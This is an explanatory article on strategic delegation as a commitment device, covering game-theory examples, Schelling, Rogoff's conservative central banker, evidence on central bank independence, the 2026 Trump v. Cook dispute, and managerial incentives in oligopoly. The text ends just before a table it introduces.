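# Strategic delegation: appointing an agent with different preferences as a commitment

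## How a delegate with different aims can serve the principal

Strategic delegation means appointing someone with different preferences to act on one's behalf in order to influence other people. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and economists have applied it to firms, governments and bargaining. For instance, a government tempted to let prices rise can hand control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

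The *principal*, whose interests are at stake, appoints a *delegate* (economists usually say "agent") to act in its place. The delegate follows its own preferences or the terms of a contract. The *outsider* is the other party in the game, whose behaviour the principal hopes to change. The outsider learns what the delegate wants, and then the two play without the principal taking part. The principal's *material payoff* is what the outcome is worth to the principal; the delegate may care about something else. A delegate with different aims will sometimes do things the principal would not have done, but the principal can still benefit because the outsider expects those things and acts differently.

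### Ordinary reasons to delegate

Principals usually delegate because the delegate has a skill they lack, more time, or better information, not to influence outsiders. A difference in aims is then normally a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list on models in which a principal relies on an informed but self-interested agent, includes a classic result by the economist Bengt Holmström: the closer the agent's preferences are to the principal's, the more discretion the principal allows. Such a principal looks for a delegate with similar aims.

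Strategic delegation reverses that advice, but only where there is an outsider to influence. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) illustrates this with a monopolist. Risk-sharing and private information aside, an owner without competitors will motivate the manager to maximise profit, because any other aim would reduce profit and there is no rival whose behaviour it could change.

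A principal may deliberately appoint a mismatched delegate for reasons other than commitment towards outsiders. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) analyses a principal who selects an agent with misaligned preferences or beliefs when there is no opponent and the agent's utility depends on the chosen action and the state of the world. The appointment alone therefore does not reveal the motive. It helps to ask whether the principal would want the same delegate if no outsider reacted to the appointment. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) rule out the ordinary motives for delegation by assuming that the delegate's decisions take no effort and that the delegate has the same information as the principal, so any remaining gain must come from the outsider's response.

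### A game with four outcomes

Suppose the principal chooses Top or Bottom and the outsider chooses Left or Right, each without seeing the other's choice. The principal's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A *best reply* is the action that serves a player best, given what the others do. Top is the principal's best reply whether the outsider plays Left or Right, because it yields 2 rather than 1 against Left and 4 rather than 3 against Right. The outsider's best reply is Left against Top (2 rather than 1) and Right against Bottom (2 rather than 0). The outsider can work out that the principal will play Top, so it plays Left, and the principal gets 2.

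Top-Left is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why game theorists rely on this concept. If everybody believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would want to deviate from it, so the belief could not last. This game has no other Nash equilibrium, so the principal has to accept Top-Left.

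The principal would rather have Bottom-Right, which is worth 3, but cannot get it by announcing "I will play Bottom." Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyzes a game with the same structure but different payoffs, and notes that a bare statement fails because the player would always want to go back on it. The opponent foresees this and ignores the statement.

Now suppose the principal appoints a delegate who prefers Bottom whatever the outsider does. The outsider knows who it is facing, so it expects Bottom and plays its best reply, Right. The principal gets 3 instead of 2, even though the delegate picks the action that is worse for the principal whatever the outsider does. The outsider gets 2 either way, so the principal's gain does not come at its expense. The delegate is not worth hiring if it costs more than the gain of 1.

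At Bottom-Right, though, the principal is tempted to switch to Top. With the outsider playing Right, the switch would raise the principal's payoff from 3 to 4 and cut the outsider's from 2 to 1. If the principal can dismiss the delegate at the last moment, it will want to, and an outsider who knows this goes back to Left. The principal then gets 2 if it dismisses the delegate and 1 if it does not. The appointment therefore has to be hard to revoke so that it works as a *commitment*, an arrangement made in advance that fixes later behaviour even when departing from it would then pay.

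The principal could reach the same outcome without a delegate if it could choose Bottom first, irrevocably, and with the outsider watching. Game theorists call this *Stackelberg leadership*. In the standard example, as Conitzer describes it, two firms compete on quantity, and one profits by committing to its output before the other moves. Appointing a delegate can give the principal the leader's position in a game where the players act simultaneously.

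A principal can sometimes do better than appointing such a delegate. Conitzer points out that a leader can gain more by committing to a *mixed strategy*, which picks each action with a fixed probability. With the numbers above, the outsider prefers Right when the probability of Bottom exceeds one third. A principal who could commit to playing Bottom just over a third of the time, and Top otherwise, would average nearly 3.67. A delegate who always wants Bottom earns the principal less, because it plays Bottom more often than is needed to bring about Right.

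### Threats that nobody would carry out

The appointment is the first move in a larger game, in which the principal decides whether to appoint a delegate and the four-outcome game follows. Nash equilibrium is too weak a requirement for games of this kind. If the outsider plans to play Left no matter whom it faces, the principal gets 1 by appointing the Bottom-loving delegate and 2 by playing in person, so it appoints nobody. Since the outsider then never meets a delegate, it loses nothing by planning to play Left against one, and its plan counts as a best reply. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but the outsider's plan is a bluff, because against a delegate bent on Bottom it would get 0 from Left and 2 from Right, and would play Right.

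A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs. It is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies still form a Nash equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. In the only such equilibrium of the larger game, the principal appoints the delegate and the outsider answers with Right.

A delegate can also make an empty threat credible. Koçkesen and Ok use a bargaining game in which one player makes a low or a high offer and the other accepts or refuses. An accepted low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, an accepted high offer gives them $1 and $5, and a refusal gives both nothing. The responder can't credibly threaten to refuse the low offer, because the proposer knows the responder would rather have $1 than nothing. So the responder hires a delegate under a contract that pays only if the delegate refuses a low offer or accepts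 a high one. A proposer who can see that contract makes the high offer. The responder gets $5 minus the cost of the arrangement, which is more than the original $1 as long as the cost is below $4. The proposer bears the whole loss, getting $1 instead of $5. The proposer has no use for a delegate of its own, since it already gets its best outcome when neither side delegates.

### What has to hold

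Delegation helps the principal in both games only because the outsider can see the delegate's aims, the principal cannot secretly change them afterwards, and the outsider's best reply shifts in the principal's favor. If any of these conditions fails, the delegate usually just makes worse choices for the principal.

*Observability*, the degree to which outsiders can see the delegate's preferences or contract before they act, seems to be a fragile basis for commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. The four-outcome game shows why this might be so. Suppose the principal moves first, the outsider receives a report of the move that is occasionally wrong, and everyone confidently expects Bottom. An outsider who receives a report of "Top" will assume it is an error and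 still play Right. The principal can therefore safely play Top and collect 4, so the expectation of Bottom cannot hold. The same problem arises when outsiders learn of a delegate's appointment through reports that are occasionally wrong.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that Bagwell's result depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. His game also always has a mixed equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a similar game, which differed in the quality of the second mover's signal. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. A little noise in what outsiders observe about the delegate is therefore probably tolerable, but a contract they cannot see at all is a harder problem.

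The condition that the principal cannot change the delegate's aims is mostly about *renegotiation*, which means changing the delegate's contract after outsiders have formed their expectations. Koçkesen and Ok assume no renegotiation once play has begun. This is a strong assumption because the principal still has a reason to renegotiate. In the four-outcome game, switching to Top would give the principal an extra payoff of 1.

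The outsider's response matters just as much. If the table gave the outsider 3 instead of 0 at Bottom-Left, Left would be its best reply to both rows. The outsider would then play Left even if it saw the delegate and found the commitment credible, and appointing the delegate would lower the principal's payoff from 2 to 1.

When each side chooses an amount, economists sort these responses into two classes. Actions are *strategic substitutes* if, when one side does more, the other's best reply is to do less. Output is the usual example, because when one firm produces more, the price falls and its rival does best to produce less. Actions are *strategic complements* if the other's best reply is to do more as well. Prices often behave this way, since a firm whose rival charges more can charge more too. An owner who wants a rival to cut output therefore looks for a manager keen to produce, while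 an owner who wants a rival to raise its price looks for a manager slow to undercut.

### Schelling on delegates

These ideas go back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so is useless. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, any price above $16,000 would cost him over $21,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he need only show the seller the bet.

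A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling imagines a buyer who acts for a board of directors and has authority to spend at most $16,000. The board cannot meet again for several months, so the buyer cannot agree to pay more, and the seller knows this. An agent may also have incentives of its own. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

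In a short section on delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives examples in which a delegate's apparent defects are useful to the employer. A firm hands its debts to a collecting agency partly so that it cannot hear the debtors' pleas. Extortionists use thugs and sadists, and governments conspicuously give authority to a military commander of known motivation, because such people would plausibly carry out a threat that had failed, when their employer might shrink from doing so. He adds that a rational player may do well to select irrational partners or agents.

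Schelling's worked example has the same logic as the four-outcome game, though one player moves second. Column first picks column I or II, and Row then picks row i or ii. Row's payoffs are 5 at i-I, 1 at ii-II and 0 elsewhere. Column receives 3 at i-I, 2 at i-II, 4 at ii-I and 5 at ii-II. If Column chooses II, Row's best reply is ii, so Column chooses II and gets 5, while Row gets 1. Row can do better by irreversibly handing its move to a third party who earns 2 at i-I, 1 at i-II, 1 at ii-I and 0 at ii-II. The third party prefers row i in either column, so Column would get only 2 from II and instead chooses I for 3, which gives Row 5. Schelling notes that even if Row has to pay the third party's earnings out of its own, it keeps 3, still more than the 1 it gets without delegating.

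Schelling also describes commitment more generally, as reducing some of one's own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly", which covers both bets and delegates. In the four-outcome game, a penalty of more than 1 for playing Top would make Bottom the principal's better choice and bring about Right, as the delegate does.

Myerson recounts that Harsanyi and Selten, who helped build the modern theory of such games, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments. Schelling's real-world cases are weaker support for his argument than his logic, because they are only illustrations and, as he admits, an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident.

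He also described how the tactic can go wrong. The seller of the house can offer the third party to the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only shifts the bargaining from the buyer to the third party. The seller may also have made a commitment. If he has bound himself to accept no less than $19,000 and the buyer's agent cannot go above $16,000, there is no sale, although both sides would have been better off with one.

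## The conservative central banker

A government that promises low inflation is much like the player who announces "I will play Bottom." Once people believe the promise, the government gains by breaking it, and people know this. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon gave it its standard monetary form in 1983. Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), showing that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

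Society, represented by its government, is the principal, and the central banker is the delegate. The outsiders are the workers and firms who set wages in money terms before they know how fast prices will rise. They only want to forecast inflation correctly, so their best reply to any banker is to expect the inflation that banker will produce.

### Why a sincere promise fails

Surprise inflation raises output for a while. When prices rise faster than wage setters expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of it. A simple version of this relationship is

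x = π − πᵉ + ε

where π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation and x is output relative to its normal level. The last term, ε, is a shock to output, such as a jump in oil prices. It averages zero and has variance σ². Society's loss is

L = π² + λ(x − k)²

Society wants zero inflation and output of k, which is somewhat above normal. It puts weight λ on output relative to inflation. Rogoff notes in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (presented in December 1986) that Barro and Gordon's reason for a positive k is that income taxes keep employment too low.

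Wage setters form their expectations first, then the shock arrives, and then the policymaker chooses inflation. This example uses λ = 1 and k = 1 and leaves out the shock for now. If wage setters expect zero inflation and the government delivers it, output is 1 short of what society wants and the loss is 1. Once expectations are set, however, the government can create inflation of 0.5, which raises output to 0.5 and cuts the loss to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

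Wage setters can make the same calculation, so they won't expect zero inflation. If they expect 0.5, the government's best choice is 0.75, which is still more than they expected. The government wants to deliver exactly what they expect only when they expect 1. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 2, twice what it would be if the government could keep its promise. The *inflation bias* is the amount by which average inflation exceeds the rate society would like, and in this model it equals λk.

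Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, Halac and Yared (2020) explain that the inconsistency arises because a central bank choosing today's inflation takes expectations formed earlier as given. It therefore ignores how its behaviour affects those expectations and overrates the benefit of stimulating output. Rogoff points out that even a government concerned only with its citizens' welfare may be tempted in this way.

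Barro and Gordon concluded that a rule should govern monetary policy. Debelle and Fischer observe in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that such a rule would need only a technical institute to carry it out, not an independent central bank. But the rule has to specify a response to every shock. Rogoff doubts that legislators could foresee them all, and remarks that economists in 1960 probably had a much poorer idea of how to respond to an oil shock than they had by the 1980s. The government could abuse a vague escape clause. Rogoff instead proposes leaving the response to the judgement of a carefully chosen person.

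### How conservative the banker should be

Let the banker have the same loss function as society, but with weight λb on output instead of λ. A banker with a lower λb is more *conservative*. Having seen the shock, and taking expectations as given, the banker chooses

π = λb(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λb)

Wage setters know λb but not the shock, so they expect the average of this expression, which works out at πᵉ = λb·k. Putting that back into the equations for inflation and output gives

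π = λb·k − λb·ε / (1 + λb)

x = ε / (1 + λb)

A lower λb reduces average inflation and does not affect average output, which stays at its normal level whoever is in charge. But it also makes the banker less willing to let inflation absorb part of a shock, so output swings more. Society's expected loss, judged by its own weight λ, is

E[L] = λk² + λb²k² + σ²(λ + λb²) / (1 + λb)²

No banker can change λk², the cost of output averaging less than society wants. The cost of the inflation bias is λb²k². The remainder is the cost of shocks, which is lowest when the banker's weight equals society's.

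To find the best banker, differentiate with respect to λb:

dE[L]/dλb = 2λb·k² − 2σ²(λ − λb) / (1 + λb)³

At λb = 0 this equals −2σ²λ, which is negative, so society gains if a banker who cares only about inflation gives output a little weight. It is positive at λb = λ, where it equals 2λk², and for any larger λb, so a banker who shares society's weight on output would do better to be slightly more conservative. The best λb therefore lies strictly between 0 and λ if there are shocks and k is positive. This is Rogoff's result that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

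Some conservatism is worthwhile however large the shocks are. A banker who puts the same weight on inflation as society does already responds to shocks in the best way, so making the banker slightly more conservative does very little harm to that response, and the benefit from lower average inflation is much larger. As the banker becomes more conservative, the response to shocks becomes more distorted and the remaining inflation bias shrinks, until further conservatism is no longer worthwhile.

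With λ = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 8, the best λb is about 0.64. The totals below include the unavoidable loss of 1.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Cost of bias | Cost of shocks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker shares society's weights (λb = 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Best conservative banker (λb ≈ 0.64) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 4.19 | 5.60 |
| Banker cares only about inflation (λb = 0) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
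| Full commitment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Under full commitment, society could bind itself to average inflation of zero and still respond to each shock as it would like. The conservative banker achieves only about 40 per cent of the improvement that full commitment would bring. After a shock of −4, output falls by 2 under a banker with society's weights, by about 2.4 under the conservative banker, and by the full 4 under a banker who cares only about inflation.

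That last banker does badly because the shocks are large. If σ² were 1 instead of 8, the best λb would be about 0.31, and a banker who cared only about inflation would produce a loss of 2, against 2.5 for one who shared society's weights. With λ = k = 1, the banker who cares only about inflation does better than the other whenever σ² is below 2. Rogoff's example of a large shock is a country that must prepare for war and needs inflation to reduce the real value of its debt. A banker who refused to allow that inflation could do great harm.

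Rogoff's model also explains why Congress complains that the central banker keeps interest rates too high and then reappoints him. Once the private sector has set its expectations, Congress wants more inflation, but when it chooses a banker for the next period, it wants people to expect less inflation.

### Removing the bias and keeping the response to shocks

Appointing a conservative central banker lowers average inflation, as society wants, but it also changes how monetary policy responds to shocks. Society would be satisfied with the response of a banker who shared society's weights.

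The economist Carl Walsh proposed in 1995 to leave the banker's weights alone and charge the banker for inflation. In the version that Rotondi (2000) sets out in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, the banker minimises society's loss plus a penalty of 2fπ, a fixed charge for each point of inflation. In the notation used above, the banker then chooses

π = [λ(πᵉ + k − ε) − f] / (1 + λ)

so wage setters expect λk − f. Setting f = λk brings expected inflation to zero. Output is ε/(1 + λ), exactly as it would be with a banker who shared society's weights and had no contract, because the charge is the same for every point of inflation and so does not affect how strongly the banker reacts to ε. In the numerical example f is 1, the cost of bias disappears, the cost of shocks stays at 4, and the loss is 5, the same as under full commitment.

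Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reaches the same outcome without any payments. The government gives the bank an inflation target equal to society's preferred rate minus the inflation bias. In the example, the preferred rate is zero and the bias is 1, so the target is −1. The banker then minimises (π + 1)² + (x − 1)². Expanding the first term gives π² + 2π + 1, which is society's own inflation term plus Walsh's penalty plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the banker's decisions, so the target creates the same incentive as Walsh's contract.

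Both schemes resemble arrangements that governments have adopted. Debelle and Fischer compare the incentive contracts to the one that the governor of New Zealand's central bank signed with the government. Svensson interprets the regimes of New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Finland as inflation targets combined with implicit targets for output or unemployment. He thinks targets are much easier to implement than contracts. But in the example inflation averages zero, so the bank misses its target of −1 by one point on average, and Svensson accepts that such targets may not be fully credible.

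*Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) gives a reason to appoint a conservative banker even though these devices seem to provide the same benefits without the drawback. In its model, wage setters receive some information about the shock before they sign contracts, so the inflation bias varies.

A small change to the model shows why that matters. Suppose wage setters learn one part of the shock, s, in advance. Monetary policy then can't surprise them about s, so it can't protect output from it, but the banker still tries. When s is negative, the banker wants more inflation, wage setters expect this, and expected inflation rises to λb(k − s). Inflation therefore varies with s, with no benefit to output. A fixed penalty or target removes the average bias, λb·k, but leaves these movements, which add λb² times the variance of s to the loss. A more conservative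 banker reduces them. The choice of λb is then the same trade-off as Rogoff's, with the variance of s in place of k².

Herrendorf and Lockwood's result applies when the government cannot adjust the banker's instructions to every state of the economy, which is surely normal. Svensson finds another reason for conservatism when output is persistent, so that a slump in one year carries over into the next. A constant target then removes only part of the bias, and even a target that varies with the state of the economy achieves the commitment outcome only if the bank is also conservative in Rogoff's sense.

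Any of these arrangements works only if wage setters know about it, and a banker's preferences have to be inferred, whereas a published target can simply be read. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain of a banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that rough knowledge would be enough to lower inflation expectations, provided the public can tell groups of candidates apart, and that a candidate's career, friends and past statements are all informative.

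### Who holds the government to its choice?

The delegate in the four-outcome game was useful only if the principal could not dismiss it at the last moment. Bennett McCallum objected to delegation in monetary policy on the same grounds. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he wrote that a contract between the government and the central bank leaves the motive for breaking a promise in place and only relocates the problem, because the government can cancel the contract it wrote.

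In the example, wage setters expect zero inflation under Walsh's contract. Once they have set wages, the government would gain 0.5, whatever the shock, by cancelling the penalty and letting inflation run half a point higher. If wage setters expect it to cancel the penalty, expected inflation goes back to 1 and the contract achieves nothing.

McCallum also denied that the problem had to arise. He argued that nothing forces a central bank to exploit expectations whenever it can, and that it can keep average inflation low while still responding to the business cycle. A bank concerned for its reputation might well behave this way. But Rogoff regards reputation as fragile, because it depends on what people believe will happen after a lapse, and models of reputation usually also allow an outcome in which the bank never gains one.

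Rogoff had considered the relocation problem nine years before McCallum's article, as the claim that the central bank is a "mere veil" for the government. He took the claim seriously, but answered that a charter the legislature can revoke still helps if revoking it takes time, because surprise inflation works only on wages already agreed. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, in a passage that Rotondi quotes, make this condition more precise by requiring that changing the institution be costly within the time horizon of existing nominal contracts. A government therefore needs to bind itself for perhaps only a few years.

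Rogoff attributes the delay to disagreement among legislators. A unanimous legislature could overrule the bank at once, but surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so some legislators will want to use their rights to stall a vote. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, develop this into a direct reply to McCallum. They describe how political institutions can make rewriting a delegation contract slower, less rewarding or impossible, and they cite the European Central Bank as a case of credible delegation.

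It may even help if the government can sometimes overrule the bank. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, as Debelle and Fischer summarise it, the government can override a conservative banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. In the numerical example, with λb at 0.64 and wage setters expecting inflation of 0.64, the government would gain only about 0.06 by overriding the banker when there is no shock, but about 0.75 after a shock of −4. With a penalty of 0.5, it would accept the banker's policy in ordinary times but override it in a severe slump. A banker who foresees this will give way just enough to avoid being overruled, so society keeps most of the reduction in average inflation and avoids the worst of the rigidity.

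Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, the article to which Rotondi's of the same name replies, is much less encouraging. He lets the government announce a penalty for the banker, then change it after wage setters have formed their expectations, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Without shocks, and with c measuring how heavy that cost is, average inflation comes to

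π = λk / (1 + c(1 + λ)²)

Costly reappointment reduces the inflation bias but does not eliminate it. With λ = k = 1, inflation is 1 when changing the penalty is free, 0.2 when c is 1, and zero only when c is infinite. At c = 1, the government announces a penalty 20 per cent above the level that would remove the bias, then cuts it to 20 per cent below that level, as everybody expected.

Jensen's more surprising result is that when a government could build a reputation over many periods, reappointment costs make zero inflation harder to sustain, even though they improve the outcome when it fails. Without delegation, the government in the example gains 0.5 by breaking its promise and loses 1 in the next period, when wage setters expect the full bias. It keeps the promise if it values next period's losses at least half as much as today's. With delegation and c = 1, it gains only 0.17 by breaking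 the promise, but the later loss also falls, to 0.2, because delegation keeps inflation fairly low even after wage setters stop trusting the government. It then keeps the promise only if it values next period's losses at least five sixths as much as today's.

That conclusion depends on leaving the banker's own reputation out of the model. Rotondi lets an independent banker announce an inflation target and build a record of meeting it, and finds that relatively high but finite reappointment costs can make the best policy credible. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* likewise finds that in economies that discount the future heavily, delegation makes zero inflation possible when the government could not achieve it alone.

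Others reply to McCallum that the public may find it hard to monitor monetary policy but easy to notice a change in the central bank's statute. Jensen answers that this assumes no changes are made in secret. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff raise the same worry about Walsh's contract, since a government could secretly compensate the banker for the penalty. Private contracts have the same problem.

McCallum seems to be right that delegation does not create commitment by itself. It commits a government only to the extent that something makes the appointment hard to reverse, and if nothing does, the banker's preferences don't matter. But for the appointment to help, dismissing the banker only has to be harder than breaking a promise about inflation, and McCallum's objection does not show that the two are equally easy.

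### What the data show about independence

The best-known evidence is a 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. As Debelle and Fischer report it, the study found that countries with more independent central banks had lower and less variable inflation, while growth and its variability were unaffected. Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Tabellini had already described independence as a free lunch, after finding that industrialised countries with more independent banks had lower inflation without lower growth.

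Rogoff's theory implies that if countries faced similar shocks and differed only in how conservative their central bankers were, those with steadier inflation would have less steady output. Debelle and Fischer found instead that in 1960–92 countries with more variable inflation also tended to have more variable growth, though the relationship is not statistically significant without Greece. They suspect that some countries suffered larger shocks and that some central banks were better at their job.

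Debelle and Fischer found that output losses during recessions were larger, on average, where the central bank was more independent. Germany's Bundesbank, which had a formidable reputation, reduced inflation by 5.95 percentage points between 1981 and 1986, while the country lost 21.2 per cent of a year's output, or about 3.6 per cent for each point. The United States lost about 1.8 per cent per point during a larger reduction between 1980 and 1984. This also fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that the Bundesbank's credibility should have reduced Germany's output loss.

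The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation holds among developed countries, but when Alex Cukierman included poorer countries in a regression, the coefficient changed sign and was statistically insignificant. One explanation is that most indices of independence record what the law says, which may have little to do with how a central bank operates. When Cukierman and colleagues instead measured how often central bank governors were replaced, they found that higher turnover was associated with higher inflation and lower growth. This measure is closer to what the theory requires because it reflects how easily governments can remove their central bankers.

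Neither correlation establishes that independence causes low inflation. A public that dislikes inflation may demand both stable prices and an independent central bank. Peter Hall credited Germany's centralised wage bargaining at least as much as the Bundesbank for low inflation, and Adam Posen argued that independence works only where a coalition in society, chiefly the financial sector, protects it. In *Cook Case Tests The Limits Of Fed Independence* (2026), an opinion article critical of independence, Alexander Salter calls the evidence decidedly mixed and suggests that the rule of law more simply explains why the same countries have stable money and insulated central banks. He also objects that insulated officials answer to nobody when policy fails, a drawback that Rogoff's loss function does not include.

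The evidence also differs from the model because independence is not the same as conservatism. A fully independent banker who weighed inflation and output as society does would still produce the full inflation bias. Debelle and Fischer note that most indices of independence include a legal mandate for stable prices, which comes close to building the result into the measure.

Carola Binder's 2018 study, which Halac and Yared cite, found that about 10 per cent of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Halac and Yared model pressure as an increase in λb, the weight that the central bank puts on output, so a government could use it to undo the appointment of a conservative without dismissing anybody. Binder's finding is consistent with this, although governments may also put the most pressure on their central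 banks when the economy is already in trouble.

### Trying to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor

The United States has long made and cancelled such commitments. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts that the Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency was almost worthless, and then decided to "tie its own hands" and put the power to create money elsewhere. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, which was chartered in 1816. President Andrew Jackson could not control the bank, so in 1832 he vetoed the extension of its charter and won re-election.

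The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause." No president had tried to remove one until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and AP's *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means for Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that her departure would have let him name a more amenable official. This reverses Rogoff's scheme, because the principal wants a less conservative delegate once expectations are in place.

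On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay while the case continued, because she had been entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The majority's reasoning is close to the theory of delegation. The justices wrote that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and this would affect how he voted. A threat of dismissal can therefore change policy even if the president never carries it out.

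The decision left much unsettled. The Court rejected both the president's claim that courts could not review his reasons and the strict definition of "cause" that Cook's lawyers wanted. Mueller (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now* that on the same day the Court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of other independent agencies without cause. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told AP that the Federal Reserve's independence had survived but was less robust than before.

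The White House then set up a three-member committee to consider whether there was cause to remove Cook, and summoned her to a hearing. On 17 November 2026 her lawyers said she would not attend, calling the process unfair and its result predetermined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Fifteen months after Trump first tried to fire her, she was still in office. Rogoff had this kind of delay in mind, and it outlasts many wage agreements.

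The courts provided only part of the Federal Reserve's protection from Trump. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, over the cost of building renovations. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026) reports that the department dropped it after a Republican senator threatened to block the nomination of Powell's successor. Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, which denied Trump another seat to fill. In November the Democrats won control of the incoming Senate, which gave them the power to reject nominees. Trump had his chosen chairman, Kevin Warsh, but was one seat short of a majority on the board, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump’s reach at the Fed*.

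These events support Rogoff's point that revocation is slow when people with the power to obstruct it disagree. McCallum's objection treats the government and the central bank as a single player, but in this case the president, the Senate and the courts did not act as one. Still, the protection depended on a single vote in the Supreme Court and on one senator's threat, and a wage setter could not have counted on either. The Court has also not yet decided whether the allegations against Cook, if true, would be sufficient cause, so it remains uncertain how difficult it is to dismiss a governor.

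## Managers paid to sell more: a race that both owners lose

The wage setters in Rogoff's model don't appoint an agent, but when two firms compete, both owners can hire managers, and each owner hopes to change how the other's manager behaves.

In 1958 the economist William Baumol suggested that firms might be maximising sales rather than profit. Three works of the 1980s explained why an owner who cares only about profit might want a manager to do that. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, describes a monopolist facing a possible entrant. The entrant will come in only if it expects no fight, and after entry the monopolist earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. A manager who would fight anyway keeps the entrant out, so the owner earns more than with a manager who maximises profit. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987),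 in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, asked what happens when competing owners all choose their managers' incentives.

### Why the rival gives way

In Fershtman and Judd's basic model, two firms sell the same product. The owners choose their managers' contracts at the same time. The managers learn both contracts and the state of the market, then choose how much to produce, again at the same time. Each manager's pay rises with

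α × profit + (1 − α) × sales

where sales means revenue, not units sold. An owner who sets α = 1 wants profit alone, and one who sets α = 0 wants revenue alone. The manager's basic salary adjusts so that the job is worth just what the manager could earn elsewhere. Hiring a manager therefore costs the owner the same whatever α is, and the profits below leave that cost out.

Since profit is revenue minus cost, the formula simplifies to revenue − α × cost. If p is the price, q the firm's output and c the cost of making a unit, the manager maximises

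(p − αc)q

A manager with α below 1 therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser whose costs are lower than they really are.

Suppose the price is 20 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 5. Manager 1's best reply to the other firm's output is

q₁ = (20 − 5α₁ − q₂) / 2

If both owners set α = 1, each firm makes 5 units, the price is 10 and each owner earns 25.

If owner 1 now sets α = 0.4, manager 1 counts only 2 of the 5 that each unit costs, so firm 1 makes 1.5 units more than before at any given output of firm 2. Manager 2 still maximises profit, and so cuts output by half a unit for every unit that firm 1 adds. Firm 1 ends up making 7 units and firm 2 makes 4, at a price of 9. Owner 1 earns 28 and owner 2 earns 16.

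All of owner 1's gain comes from firm 2 cutting its output. If firm 1 had made 7 units while firm 2 stayed at 5, the price would have been 8 and owner 1 would have earned only 21. Firm 2's cut of one unit raises the price by 1 on each of firm 1's 7 units, which brings owner 1's profit to 28.

If owner 1 were sure that owner 2 would keep to α = 1, it would do slightly better with α = 0.25. The firms would then make 7.5 and 3.75 units, and the owners would earn about 28.1 and 14.1. A Stackelberg leader, which moves first, would get the same result. *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly* (Scrimitore, 2010) traces this equivalence to Vickers and shows that it holds only when a single firm delegates.

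### When both owners do it

Owner 2 can offer the same kind of contract. If both set α = 0.4, each firm makes 6 units, the price falls to 8 and each owner earns 18. Owner 1's profit comes first in each cell.

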